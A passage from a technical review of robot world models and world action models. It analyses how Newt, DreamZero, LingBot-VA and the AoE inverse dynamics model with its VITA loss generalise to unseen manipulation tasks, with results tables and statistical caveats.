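Pretraining clearly made learning faster, but it is less clear how much the dynamics model contributed, because Newt's encoder, value function and policy were also transferred, and the policy had learned partly by imitation. Separating these contributions would require transferring the dynamics model alone, or comparing Newt with an imitation policy pretrained on the same tasks. The final score is also about twice Newt's average on its training tasks, perhaps because the held-out tasks were easier or because practising one task at a time is easier.

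The low score before practice is closer to measuring what people usually mean by generalisation to new tasks. Newt's creators don't expect it to work reliably on unseen tasks without further training, according to its model card, which AlphaNeural reproduces. Running 100,000 steps is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot taking ten actions a second would need almost three hours, plus time to put the objects back after each attempt.

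Unfamiliar words in the instructions caused some of Newt's failures. On six unseen tasks that required pushing an unfamiliar object, Newt succeeded in 0.3% of attempts with the correct instruction. When the researchers replaced the object's name with "cube", a word from training, success rose to 21%. On tasks that required picking up an unfamiliar object, the same substitution reduced success from 10.5% to zero. All ten tasks changed the object but kept a familiar kind of motion, so they don't test new task categories either.

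Newt's design makes this sensitivity more likely. Its dynamics model is $z' = d(z, a, g)$, where $z$ is the internal state, $a$ the action and $g$ the encoded instruction. Including $g$ makes sense because the instruction identifies which body the model is controlling. But how a box moves when an arm pushes it doesn't depend on how the instruction describes the box. If the wording can change the predicted physics, the model hasn't fully separated how the world works from what the robot should do, and that separation was the main argument for reusing the model.

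Researchers have since built on this work. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) extends the benchmark with 427 hours of video and ten new held-out tasks, which makes it possible to study models that predict images. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) adapts models trained on 70 tasks to ten new ones at once, with the aim of preserving their performance on the old ones. This matters in practice for any system that needs more training for each new task, since the training can overwrite what the system learned before.

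### What transferred and what each task still needed

V-JEPA 2-AC is a clearer example of shared dynamics than Newt because it used the same weights for every task in both laboratories, and only the goal images changed. *PWM*, which was tested in simulation, also pretrains one world model on recorded data from many tasks, but then uses it to train a separate policy for each task in less than ten minutes. Newt transferred more of its components, but it also needed more for each new task: a new instruction, a reward and a period of practice.

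| System | Reused across tasks | Supplied for each new task |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Encoder and dynamics | A goal picture, and two more for picking and placing |
| V-JEPA 2.1 for navigation | Encoder | A goal picture, after training new dynamics on navigation data |
| Newt | Encoder, dynamics, values and policy | An instruction, a reward and, for good results, 100,000 steps of practice |

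These requirements become harder to meet as tasks become less familiar. A picture can show a smooth shirt or an untied shoe even if the robot has never produced either, so in principle a planner could attempt ironing without any demonstrations. Some goals, such as a tight screw, can't be checked from a picture. And if untying a shoe needs a series of intermediate pictures, the person who supplies them has already worked out much of the plan. Rewards remove the need for pictures, but someone has to define them. In a simulator that takes a few lines of code, because the program tracks the position of every object, but a real robot would need some way to measure how well a shirt is ironed.

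The dynamics model also needs training data relevant to the new task. V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained on a million hours of video, which probably include many people untying their shoes. But its action predictor learned the effects of a gripper's movements from 62 hours of Droid recordings, which may contain very few knots. Nobody knows yet whether what the encoder learned is enough to make up for this. One could test it by training V-JEPA 2-AC on robot data without any recordings of cord or cloth, giving it goal pictures of untied shoes and folded towels, and comparing it with an imitation policy that uses the same encoder, robot data and pictures.

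## DreamZero: predicting video and actions together on tasks absent from training

In early 2026, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA ran an experiment of roughly this kind with DreamZero, their world action model. They had robots try to iron clothes, untie ribbons and do other tasks that weren't in the training recordings, and compared DreamZero with VLAs trained on the same recordings. DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLA. This result is the strongest direct evidence that a robot trained to predict video can attempt new kinds of task without demonstrations. But DreamZero differed from the VLAs in several ways besides prediction, and some of the new tasks were more like the training tasks than you would guess from their names.

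### One network for frames and commands

DreamZero starts from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that turns a picture and a text description into a video. A Wan model also did best in the swinging-lamp tests. Ye and colleagues changed little of the model's structure so that it would keep what it had learned from web video. They added small networks that take in the robot's joint positions and motor commands and output new motor commands, and they tiled the images from the robot's cameras into a single frame.

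DreamZero works in chunks of 1.6 seconds. For the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, a chunk covers 8 video frames and 48 steps of motor commands. It generates the frames and commands together by flow matching. Suppose one command should turn a joint by 3 degrees, and the noise for that command is −1. At noise level $t = 0.25$, the network receives $0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times (-1) = 0$. It should output the direction from the noise to the command, which is $3 - (-1) = 4$. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 adds $0.75 \times 4 = 3$, which takes the value from 0 to 3. The encoded video frames go through the same process at the same noise level.

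For a recording with $K$ chunks, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w(t_k)\left\| u_\theta\big([z^k_{t_k}, a^k_{t_k}];\, \mathcal{C}_k, c, q_k, t_k\big) - \big([z^k_1, a^k_1] - [z^k_0, a^k_0]\big)\right\|^2\right],$$

where $u_\theta$ is the network's output, $z$ stands for video and $a$ for actions, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark noise and clean data. The network also receives the earlier chunks $\mathcal{C}_k$, the instruction $c$ and the joint readings $q_k$, and $w$ gives some noise levels more weight than others. The earlier chunks contain real frames, so the network learns to continue from what the cameras recorded.

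When the robot is running, DreamZero predicts a chunk and the robot carries out the commands in it. The program then replaces the predicted frames with the real camera images, which keeps prediction errors from building up. If DreamZero predicted that the sponge would reach the edge of the table but it slipped, the next prediction starts from an image of the slipped sponge.

V-JEPA 2-AC also uses a new image after each move, but it compares hundreds of possible actions and needs a picture of the goal. DreamZero needs only an instruction, generates one future and follows it. This takes much less computation, but the robot cannot tell when a different action would have worked better. DreamZero can use at most the last 6.6 seconds of images, so in a long task it may not account for what the robot has already done.

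Many video generators produce all frames of a clip at once. To fit a whole task into a clip of fixed length, engineers have to skip frames, which distorts the speed of movement and makes it harder to match frames to commands. DreamZero generates its chunks one after another and keeps the original frame rate. A version of DreamZero that generated all frames at once made the same progress on easy tasks, but it moved less smoothly and ran three to four times slower.

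### Speeding it up to 7 Hz

Without any optimisation, DreamZero takes about 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would spend most of its time waiting. Ye and colleagues therefore have the robot carry out its latest chunk of movement while the network plans the next from the newest images. To keep the robot responsive, they aimed for a planning time below 0.2 seconds.

Much of the speed-up comes from engineering that barely changes the output. At each denoising step, the network runs once with the instruction and once without, and the program combines the results so that the output follows the instruction more closely. Two chips can do both runs at the same time. When successive steps point in nearly the same direction, the program reuses the earlier result, which cuts the number of steps that need the full network from 16 to about 4. On NVIDIA's GB200 chips, these two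 changes bring the planning time to roughly 1.1 seconds. More efficient low-level code reduces it to about 0.39 seconds, and storing numbers with fewer bits reduces it to about 0.34.

The last improvement requires a change in training. To plan faster still, the network has to produce finished commands in a single denoising step, while the predicted frames are still mostly noise. Ordinary training doesn't prepare it for this because frames and commands always share a noise level. A variant called DreamZero-Flash gives the frames their own level,

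$$t^{\text{video}} = 1 - \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(7, 1),$$

which averages 0.125 instead of 0.5, where 0 is pure noise. The commands keep a level drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The network therefore often practises producing commands from a very noisy picture of the future.

This cuts the planning time to 0.15 seconds, or about seven plans per second, and makes the system 38 times faster than at the start. Ye and colleagues tested how the speedup affects performance at clearing a table. With four denoising steps, DreamZero achieved 83% task progress. With one step, DreamZero achieved 52% and DreamZero-Flash 74%. The standard errors are 6 to 10 points, so the gap between 83% and 74% may be partly chance.

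If a robot can act well on a predicted video that is still mostly noise, as the DreamZero-Flash result suggests, it may not need a detailed picture of the future while it is running. Later experiments with Fast-WAM and OpenWAM-Study test this by removing prediction at run time.

### Trials on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of recordings with the AgiBot G1 robot in 22 places, including homes, restaurants, supermarkets and offices. They wanted variety instead of many repetitions of the same task. Operators chose three broad tasks for each recording, such as tidying a table or hanging up clothes. After 50 recordings of a task, the researchers removed it from the list, and the operators had to propose new tasks. The 7,200 recordings average 4.4 minutes. Each contains about 42 short steps, for a total of roughly 300,000.

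They trained DreamZero and two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on this data, with the same batch size and number of training steps. They trained two versions of each VLA, one starting from a network that had seen only images and text, and the other from the published model, which had already learned from thousands of hours of data from various robots. DreamZero had no earlier robot training, so the versions that started from published models had the advantage of more robot data.

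The tests used ten familiar tasks and ten tasks absent from training. Each of four robots attempted every task twice, in different surroundings and with different objects, so each model made 80 attempts on each set. The test sites were also in a different region from where the operators had recorded the training data. The table shows average task progress.

| Model | Familiar tasks | Tasks absent from training |
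|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA with earlier robot training | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs without earlier robot training | Near zero | Below 1% |

Both sets of tasks test a policy in a new environment with new objects, but the second set also uses tasks absent from training. If prediction were especially useful for new tasks, DreamZero's proportional lead should be clearly larger on the second set. It was only slightly larger, as DreamZero made 2.3 times as much progress as the best VLA on familiar tasks and 2.4 times as much on new ones. DreamZero's progress on new tasks was 64% of its progress on familiar ones, compared with 59% for the VLA.

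This comparison is rough, because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty and partial credit for reaching towards an object probably inflates the VLAs' scores on new tasks. Still, the figures fit a simpler explanation: DreamZero works better than the VLAs in unfamiliar places, whatever the task. Researchers could check this by testing new tasks with the same objects and in the same rooms that the operators used to record the training data.

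DreamZero's average is also very uncertain. Ye and colleagues report 38.3% for nine of the ten new tasks, with a standard error of 7.6 points. That error must reflect differences between tasks, because the standard error of 72 independent scores between 0% and 100% could be at most about 6 points. If the best VLA's average was equally uncertain, the 23-point gap between the two models is a little over two standard errors of that gap. A real difference is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

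The gap mostly closed when the researchers trained the models further on demonstrations of a specific task. They used 33 hours of shirt folding, 12 hours of fruit packing and 40 hours of table clearing, then ran ten attempts per task. DreamZero did clearly better than the published VLAs at packing fruit and about as well at the other two tasks. Its advantage, whether from prediction or something else, seems to be greatest when the robot has had little practice at the task.

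### Nine successes in forty attempts

The second experiment used a one-armed Franka robot and Droid, a public dataset also used to train V-JEPA 2-AC. Other researchers can check this test more easily because Ye and colleagues have released the trained model. They chose 20 familiar tasks and 20 tasks whose verbs don't occur in Droid, and ran each task twice. For the new verbs, the table shows the completed attempts with their Wilson intervals, and how far the robot got when it didn't finish.

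| Policy | Task progress | Completed attempts | 95% interval | Progress in incomplete attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 9 of 40 | 12–38% | 34% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 5 of 40 | 5–26% | 21% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 33% | 3 of 40 | 3–20% | 28% |

The last column assumes that a completed attempt scores 100%. DreamZero's 49% progress, for example, is equivalent to 19.6 completed attempts. It completed nine, so the remaining 10.6 come from its 31 incomplete attempts, an average of 34% each. The same calculation for $\pi_{0.5}$ gives 10.2 from incomplete attempts. DreamZero's six additional completions therefore account for almost the whole gap in progress between the two.

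DreamZero succeeded in only six more attempts than $\pi_{0.5}$ and four more than GR00T N1.6, and the difference from GR00T N1.6 has a p-value of about 0.38. Because each task was attempted twice, DreamZero's nine successes could represent between five and nine of the 20 tasks, compared with two or three for $\pi_{0.5}$. The AgiBot results also favour DreamZero, which makes both sets of results more believable, but the Franka trials alone wouldn't show that DreamZero completes more new tasks than GR00T N1.6.

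### How new were the new tasks?

Ye and colleagues count folding socks as an unseen task even when the robot has trained on folding shirts. Their ten unseen AgiBot tasks include both new kinds of task and variations on familiar ones. The table compares these ten with the ten familiar tasks from the same experiment.

| New task | Closest familiar task | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | Stacking bowls and cups | Mostly the object |
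| Folding a map | Folding shirts and shorts | Paper instead of cloth |
| Taking a straw out of a cup | Taking fruit out of a bag | One arm has to hold the cup |
| Removing a hat from a mannequin | Picking up a fork or cup | Lifting a hat off a head |
| Ironing | Wiping a table | The iron, and cloth that may drag |
| Painting, and drawing a circle | Picking up a pen; wiping | Guiding the tip of a tool |
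| Untying a knot | None | Pulling two loops apart |
| Shaking hands | None | Moving rhythmically with a person |
| Pulling a cart | None | Pulling a heavy object along |

These judgements are debatable, and the training data cover far more than the ten familiar tasks. The data include some 300,000 short steps, so operators probably made motions similar to those in the new tasks for other purposes, even though Ye and colleagues describe the new tasks as entirely absent from training.

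DreamZero achieved 85.7% progress at removing the hat and 59.2% at shaking hands. It must have scored about 50% at pulling the cart, because leaving that task out lowers the average from 39.5% to 38.3%. The other seven tasks then average about 29%. The handshake and cart scores are encouraging because those tasks are two of the clearest examples of new motions. But both, like removing a hat, need only one grasp followed by a simple movement. The remaining seven include the tasks that depend most on how materials behave, such as untying, ironing and folding paper.

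The instructions also helped the robot a lot. For the shoelace, the instruction was to grasp both loops at the same time and move its arms apart until the lace came undone. A person had already worked out how to untie it, and the robot had to turn the description into movement. That is still difficult, but it is easier than being told only to "untie the shoelace". Detailed descriptions may also suit a video generator, which learned from captioned video. Three of the four example scenes for this task showed a ribbon or knot on a box or package instead of a shoe. For ironing, the instruction was to grasp the iron and move it across the garment, which doesn't require the robot to remove any creases.

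Ye and colleagues also tried DreamZero on more than 100 other tasks, such as popping a balloon and pressing a lift button, and published videos of the attempts. The videos show what DreamZero can do on a good attempt, but not how often it succeeds.

### Failures in the actions and in the video

Ye and colleagues think the published VLAs grasped at objects regardless of the instruction because they had overfitted to picking and placing, which dominated their training data. This resembles the experiments in which VLAs picked up the usual object after the instruction changed, although Ye and colleagues describe the behaviour without giving counts.

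Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in its predicted video. In one example, the robot was supposed to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. DreamZero generated a video of the robot passing the marker from its left hand to its right, and the real robot did the same. In another, the robot had to open an oven and put bread inside, but the video showed it picking up the bread first. The real robot did this too and got stuck at the closed oven with the bread in its gripper.

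Ye and colleagues conclude that a better video generator would directly make a better robot. Their comparison of two model sizes fits this. On easy tasks, the version built on a 5-billion-parameter generator achieved 21% progress, against 50% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and the smaller one was more likely to generate things that weren't there. The LIBERO test by Zhao and colleagues also supports this conclusion, since their inverse dynamics model worked far better with recorded video of new tasks than with generated video.

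If most failures do begin in the video, the step from video to commands is carrying over to new tasks, as the WAM factorisation assumes. But in both examples, DreamZero also makes the kind of mistake that Ye and colleagues saw in VLAs. Passing an object between hands and picking up food are probably common in the training data. DreamZero seems to have predicted a familiar behaviour instead of the instructed one, so training on video didn't eliminate this kind of mistake. Replacing predicted frames with real ones doesn't help in such cases either, because it corrects the bread's position but not the behaviour the model predicts.

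The close match between video and action also doesn't prove that the robot follows the video. A single network generates both, so one error in processing the instruction could make both the frames and the commands wrong, without the frames causing the commands. To test whether the robot follows the video, researchers would have to change the predicted frames and see whether the actions change too. Ye and colleagues don't count how many failures began in the video, so their claim that "most" did rests on their own judgement.

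### What else differed between DreamZero and the VLAs

DreamZero beat VLAs that had trained on the same robot recordings, so the recordings can't explain the difference. Several other things changed along with the prediction objective:

- DreamZero started from a network trained on web video, and the VLAs from networks trained on images and text.
- DreamZero is larger. On its leaderboard for simulated tasks, NVIDIA lists it with 14 billion parameters and GR00T N1.6 with 3 billion.
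- DreamZero receives several seconds of earlier images, and the researchers didn't test how much this history helps.

The first of these matters most for whether prediction teaches physical cause and effect. DreamZero may do well because its network had already learned from web video how people handle objects, in which case training it to predict robot video might add little. Or the prediction objective may be essential, because without it the network could lose or fail to use what it had learned. One could separate these explanations by training the pretrained Wan to output only actions, and by training a pretrained image-and-text network to predict frames as well as actions. Ye and colleagues did neither. Fast-WAM and OpenWAM-Study come closer to separating the two explanations.

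The DreamZero paper also reports smaller experiments on model size and data, and the table shows the most relevant ones. All these models trained for half as many steps as in the main experiments, with a quarter as many examples per step.

| Model | Parameters | Robot data | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Varied | 50% ± 6.3 |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Repetitive | 33% ± 4.2 |
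| DreamZero | 5 billion | Varied | 21% ± 4.2 |
| VLA | 14 billion | Varied | 0% |
| VLA | 5 billion | Varied | 0% |

The large VLA's score of zero shows that size alone isn't enough, but because the smaller one also scored zero, the test can't show whether a larger VLA would do better. Neither VLA in this table had earlier robot training, and the main trials had already shown that such VLAs make almost no progress on this data. The researchers also built these VLAs by cutting larger language models in half and attaching an action network, which may not be the best way to use 14 billion parameters. A VLA of that size with the usual robot pretraining would have been a stronger baseline.

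The comparison of robot data has a similar gap. Both datasets contain 500 hours, but the repetitive one covers only 70 tasks, with objects in similar positions each time. DreamZero made 17 points more progress when trained on the varied data, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. Ye and colleagues suggest that DreamZero gets most of its ability to predict video from pretraining, and mainly has to learn which commands produce which movements. Varied data would help with this because it shows the arms in many positions and situations.

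This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers reported no VLA trained on the repetitive data, so the table can't show whether variety helps WAMs more than it helps VLAs. It also doesn't measure performance on new tasks, because all five models attempted the same easy jobs of moving fruit, taking it out of a bag and wiping up a mess. The most direct evidence that varied data matter comes from familiar tasks in new surroundings.

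On the same NVIDIA leaderboard, DreamZero completed 308 of 1,200 attempts (25.7%), compared with 7.2% for GR00T N1.6, but eleven entries ranked above DreamZero.

### Learning a task from video alone

A WAM can also learn from video without motor commands. Ye and colleagues recorded nine of the ten new tasks, eight times each with a different two-armed robot called YAM and eight times each with people. They left out the cart task because they couldn't record it with YAM. The robot videos lasted 20 minutes in total and the human videos 12 minutes. They then trained DreamZero further on an equal mixture of these videos and the original AgiBot data. On the new videos, they trained it only to predict frames.

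| Extra training | Task progress on the nine tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% ± 7.6 |
| Videos of people | 54.3% ± 10.4 |
| Videos of the YAM robot | 55.4% ± 9.5 |

Unlike the zero-shot trials, this experiment tested DreamZero on tasks it had been shown in videos. The model still had no data on which AgiBot commands would untie a knot, but its training now included eight recordings of knots being untied. If the improvement is real, it supports the idea behind the WAM design that a model can learn how a task unfolds from video and how to control the robot from robot data. For many practical purposes this would be nearly as useful as zero-shot success, because filming a person for a minute or two is much easier than steering a robot through the task.

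The improvement is less certain than the averages suggest. If the results are treated as independent, the gains of 16 and 17 points are only about 1.2 and 1.4 standard errors. Because all three models attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could be more convincing. Ye and colleagues compared the new models with the original DreamZero, which hadn't had the 10,000 extra training steps. A better control would be DreamZero trained for the same number of extra steps on videos of unrelated tasks, which would show whether the robot learned from the content of the videos or just benefited from more training.

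They also moved DreamZero to the YAM robot, using 55 recordings of 11 tasks, or about 30 minutes of data with motor commands. The robot could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects that weren't in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. Ye and colleagues think DreamZero could learn so quickly because it only had to learn how YAM's commands relate to movements, and because both robots have two arms with similar grippers. They don't report a success rate for this result. The robot and objects were new, but picking and placing was already a familiar task.

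DreamZero needs two GB200 chips to run at 7 Hz, while some VLAs run at more than 20 Hz on consumer hardware. Ye and colleagues also expect it to struggle with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key, because broad data contain few close repetitions of such movements. Wide variety in the training data helps with unfamiliar motions but not with the high precision that a new task may also demand.

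### Later systems

NVIDIA is building its next robot model, GR00T 2, on DreamZero's design. According to NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?*, GR00T 2 succeeds at new tasks in new environments more than twice as often as leading VLAs. This is a stronger claim than DreamZero's twofold gain, which measured task progress rather than completed tasks. On the Franka arm, DreamZero completed tasks 1.8 times as often as GR00T N1.6 and 3 times as often as $\pi_{0.5}$, but these ratios are uncertain because the counts are small.

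Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* that a generator designed to make attractive videos is a poor starting point for a robot. For LingBot-VA 2.0, from the company Robbyant, they instead trained their own generator from scratch on images, web video and robot data, so that it always predicts forwards in time. They also point out that successive chunks of video often look so similar that a network trained to predict only the next chunk can get a low error by copying the current image, without learning how anything moves.

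Their remedy is to make the network predict up to three further chunks during training. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks, a model trained this way needed 20,000 steps to match what the ordinary version achieved in 45,000. This supports the idea that the choice of prediction target affects what a robot learns, although the model was trained on many demonstrations of every task in the test.

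LingBot-VA 2.0 also predicts how the robot's current movement will change the scene and plans the next movement from that prediction, which makes it closer to a forward dynamics model than DreamZero is. Zhang and colleagues report its speed as 225 Hz, counting individual motor commands. The model takes 142 milliseconds to produce 32 commands, so it makes about seven plans per second, much like DreamZero.

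The DreamZero paper says the model can do new tasks zero-shot "in some settings", but most of its measurements don't test this. For the four real tasks with reported success rates, such as sorting fruit and tidying a drawer, the model first trained on 20 demonstrations of each. A separate demonstration used four tasks absent from training. The researchers had trained the model to put certain objects on certain plates, such as a white cup on a white plate and a silver cup on a silver plate. They then showed it a video of a person making a different pairing, such as the white cup on the silver plate, and the robot copied it.

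This ability is useful because the policies that confused camera angle with task failed at this kind of recombination. But a new pairing of object and plate isn't a new task category, and the video showed the robot what to do. Zhang and colleagues give examples but no success rate.

Runway, a company known for video generators, released a WAM called Praxis-1 in September 2026. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* says that video pretraining gives the model a head start on a new robot body, before engineers fine-tune it for their own hardware. The weights are open, so other researchers can test the model on new kinds of task, but the head start Runway advertises is for new robot bodies.

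## Executing predicted videos of unseen tasks

DreamZero uses one network to produce both video and commands, so its trials couldn't show which of the two caused its failures. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues separated video prediction from command generation. They gave an inverse dynamics model both recorded and predicted videos of tasks absent from training. A simulated robot often succeeded with the recorded videos but almost never with the predicted ones.

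### One inverse dynamics model for every video

An inverse dynamics model trained on the test tasks can hide errors in a predicted video, because it may already have learned what the robot should do next. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained their model, AoE ("Align Once, Evaluate Everywhere"), without the test tasks. They used 9,637 hours of data: 5,157 from real robots, 3,758 from simulation and 722 filmed from people's own viewpoint. AoE takes two camera images and the robot's current state, and outputs the movement that leads from the first image to the second. Its weights stay fixed after training.

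The test has three stages:

1. The simulated robot replays the commands from a recorded demonstration, which shows how well it can do without any model.
2. AoE recovers commands from the video of that demonstration, and the robot carries them out.
3. A video generator receives the opening image and the instruction and predicts the rest of the video. AoE recovers commands from that.

The researchers used Cosmos and Wan2.2 to generate the videos. For the LIBERO test, they trained both models on a related set of 90 tasks, excluding any that also appear in the test. For RoboTwin, they split 50 tasks for two-armed robots in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. RoboTwin has an easy version with tidy scenes and a hard version with randomised ones.

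| Source of the commands | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| AoE with recorded video | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| AoE with Cosmos video | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| AoE with Wan2.2 video | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| AoE with Cosmos, best of 50 videos | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| AoE with Wan2.2, best of 50 videos | 4.6% | 6.6% | 5.8% |

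Replaying the recorded commands fails in over a quarter of LIBERO attempts, presumably because fixed commands can't correct for small differences in the simulation. On tasks it never trained on, AoE succeeds about four fifths as often as replay does. With video predicted by Cosmos, the robot succeeded from only seven of 2,000 starting positions, and with video predicted by Wan2.2, from six.

The "best of 50" rows count a starting position as solved if any of its 50 predicted videos led to success. If Cosmos's videos had succeeded independently at their average rate, about 16% of starting positions would have had at least one success. The actual figure was 5.9%, so the successes cluster in a few positions, and sampling more videos helps little in the others.

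In a smaller test by Zhao and colleagues, most failures appeared only when generated images replaced recorded ones. The test used 300 LIBERO attempts in which the recorded commands worked and the gripper was visible. Converting the commands into AoE's format and back left success at 98.0%. Recovering them from recorded images gave 93.7%, or 91.3% when the images were first compressed as a video generator does. With generated images, success fell to 2.0%. AoE's difficulty with the look of generated images probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because a separate method that calculates the movement geometrically fell from 92.0% on recorded images to 3.0% on generated ones.

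The comparison depends on a good inverse dynamics model. After training on 500 hours of data, AoE succeeded with only 1.7% of recorded videos, so a weaker model would have made the recorded videos look nearly as useless as the predicted ones.

### Plausible videos that fail

The predicted videos often look convincing, even when they fail on execution. Zhao and colleagues showed 200 videos from each source to three raters, who didn't know where a video came from or whether it had worked. Most raters found 77% of the Cosmos videos plausible and thought 67.5% showed the task completed, but only one of the 200 worked when executed.

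In the failed videos, the researchers saw grippers that looked flat, fingers in impossible positions and objects that didn't match the opening image. They concluded that the generators use their capacity on irrelevant background. To test which errors matter, they edited short stretches of recorded video. Shifting the gripper relative to the object by four pixels cut the success rate from 75.5% to 23.0%, though raters still found 86% of the edited videos plausible. A background edit of the same size left the success rate at 72.5%.

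They also repaired generated videos by pasting in parts of the true frames. The success rate was 1.5% without repair, 3.0% after repairing the background, 18.5% after repairing the gripper, and still only 32.0% after repairing the area where the gripper and object meet. These results show where the most harmful errors are, but not how a generator divides its capacity.

Standard measures of image quality miss these errors. Given one predicted image that led to success and one that didn't, SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, would rank the successful one higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the actions that AoE recovers from the predicted and true images raises this to 79%.

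*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap with other generators. Its videos scored close to the maximum on a benchmark of visual plausibility, but in one of them an object rose when the fingers had only touched it. In 80 attempts, ten on each of eight robot tasks, the generator Wan2.6 succeeded 18 times without training on the tasks. A version of Cosmos succeeded 4 times before training on the tasks and 39 times after training on 50 recordings of each. These rates are well above those of Zhao and colleagues, perhaps partly because the benchmark's inverse dynamics model had trained on the same tasks and could compensate for distorted images.

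### The VITA loss

Zhao and colleagues added a vision-to-action (VITA) loss to the generators' training, which penalises a visual error according to how much it changes the action that AoE recovers. Let $o_t$ be the current image, $o_{t+i}$ a later recorded image and $\hat o_{t+i}$ the generator's prediction of it. AoE produces actions by flow matching, so its output $f$ is a direction from noise to an action, and $v^\star$ is the correct direction. The two terms are

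$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}\left\|f(o_t,\hat o_{t+i}) - f(o_t,o_{t+i})\right\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{GT}} = \mathbb{E}\left\|f(o_t,\hat o_{t+i}) - v^\star\right\|^2.$$

The matching term is low when AoE recovers the same action from the predicted image as from the recorded one. The ground-truth term is low when the action recovered from the predicted image is the one the robot made. If the robot moved 10 centimetres but AoE recovers 9 from the recorded image, the sum of the two terms is lowest when AoE recovers 9.5 from the predicted image. The matching term is useful because the ground-truth term has no target when the gripper leaves the camera's view.

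Training sends the error back through AoE to the predicted image and adjusts only the generator. If the prediction differs from the true image by a small error $\Delta o$, the matching term is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} \approx \Delta o^\top\, \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top J\right] \Delta o,$$

where $J$ measures how much AoE's output changes when each pixel changes. Suppose an error of one unit at the gripper's edge changes the recovered movement by 2 millimetres, and the same error on the wall changes it by 0.01 millimetres. An ordinary pixel loss treats the two errors equally. The matching term gives them penalties of 4 and 0.0001, so the generator gains far more by correcting the gripper.

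With VITA, success on the unseen LIBERO tasks rose to 47.0% for Wan2.2 and 51.7% for Cosmos, compared with 57.0% for recorded video. On RoboTwin, Wan2.2 reached 59.6% in the easy version and 40.4% in the hard one, while Cosmos reached 57.7% and 36.4%. Neither generator had trained on examples of the test tasks, so what they learned about drawing a gripper accurately carried over to new tasks. However, the ground-truth term needs recordings with known robot actions, so VITA can't use ordinary web video in the same way.

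### Smaller gains in complete policies

Zhao and colleagues also added VITA to two world action models, LingBot-VA and FastWAM. These models produce their own commands, so they don't use AoE once the robot is running. The table shows their success without and with VITA.

| Model | Unseen LIBERO tasks | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 11.2% → 23.6% | 51.5% → 55.9% | 9.3% → 17.5% |
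| LingBot-VA | Not reported | 35.1% → 47.2% | 19.2% → 31.6% |

Only the first column clearly tests unseen tasks. LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of familiar tasks, and the RoboTwin column shows models trained on tidy scenes and tested on randomised ones.

VITA roughly doubled FastWAM's success rate on unseen tasks, even though FastWAM doesn't generate video while the robot is running. The same amount of extra ordinary training left its success rate at 11.5%, and training it to match general image features gave 11.8%. Rewarding smooth recovered motion gave 14.5%. A smooth motion can still miss the object, which may be why this reward helped less than VITA. *EVA* (2026) uses a related reward, which favours videos whose recovered motion is smooth and within the robot's limits.

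A poor teacher model can reduce performance. VITA improved LingBot-VA's results on LIBERO-Plus only after the teacher, AoE, had trained on enough data. The threshold was somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours.

### Why camera coordinates transfer

AoE describes a movement as the camera sees it. For each arm, it outputs the gripper's start and end positions in the image, its change in distance from the camera, its rotation and the gripper command. Ordinary geometry then converts this into a command for the robot. If the gripper ends at pixel position $(u, v)$ and distance $z$, its position in the robot's coordinates is

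$$p = R^\top\left(z\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix} - \mathbf{t}\right),$$

where $K$ describes the camera's lens, and $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ describe where the camera is and which way it points.

Suppose the gripper moves 50 pixels to the right in the image at a constant distance of 1 metre from the camera, and the lens has a focal length of 500 pixels. The gripper has moved $50 \times 1/500 = 0.1$ metres to the camera's right. This is also the robot's right if the camera stands behind the robot, but it is the robot's left if the camera faces the robot. A model that outputs positions in the robot's coordinates (a "3D pose") has to output movements in opposite directions for the same change in the image, so it has to learn each laboratory's camera arrangement. AoE can produce the same output for both camera arrangements, and the formula then converts it to the robot's coordinates.

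Zhao and colleagues trained a version of AoE that outputs 3D poses. It fitted its training data better than the camera version did, but made about twice the error on held-out data. On unseen tasks, it succeeded in 0% of attempts without demonstrations and 2.3% with ten, compared with 29.2% and 37.8% for the camera version. V-JEPA 2-AC had a related problem, since it had to infer from the image which way the robot's "left" pointed. AoE avoids this only because someone supplies the camera's position, and it doesn't work when the gripper is out of view for long.

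*Action Representation for Spatial Generalization in Robot World Models* (Sun, 2026) studied a similar choice for forward models. In a simulation of fruit peeling, a network predicts how much peel and flesh a stroke of the blade will remove. It receives the blade's path in one of three coordinate systems, fixed to the room, the fruit or the patch of surface under the blade. An error of 1 means the network does about as well as guessing the average outcome.

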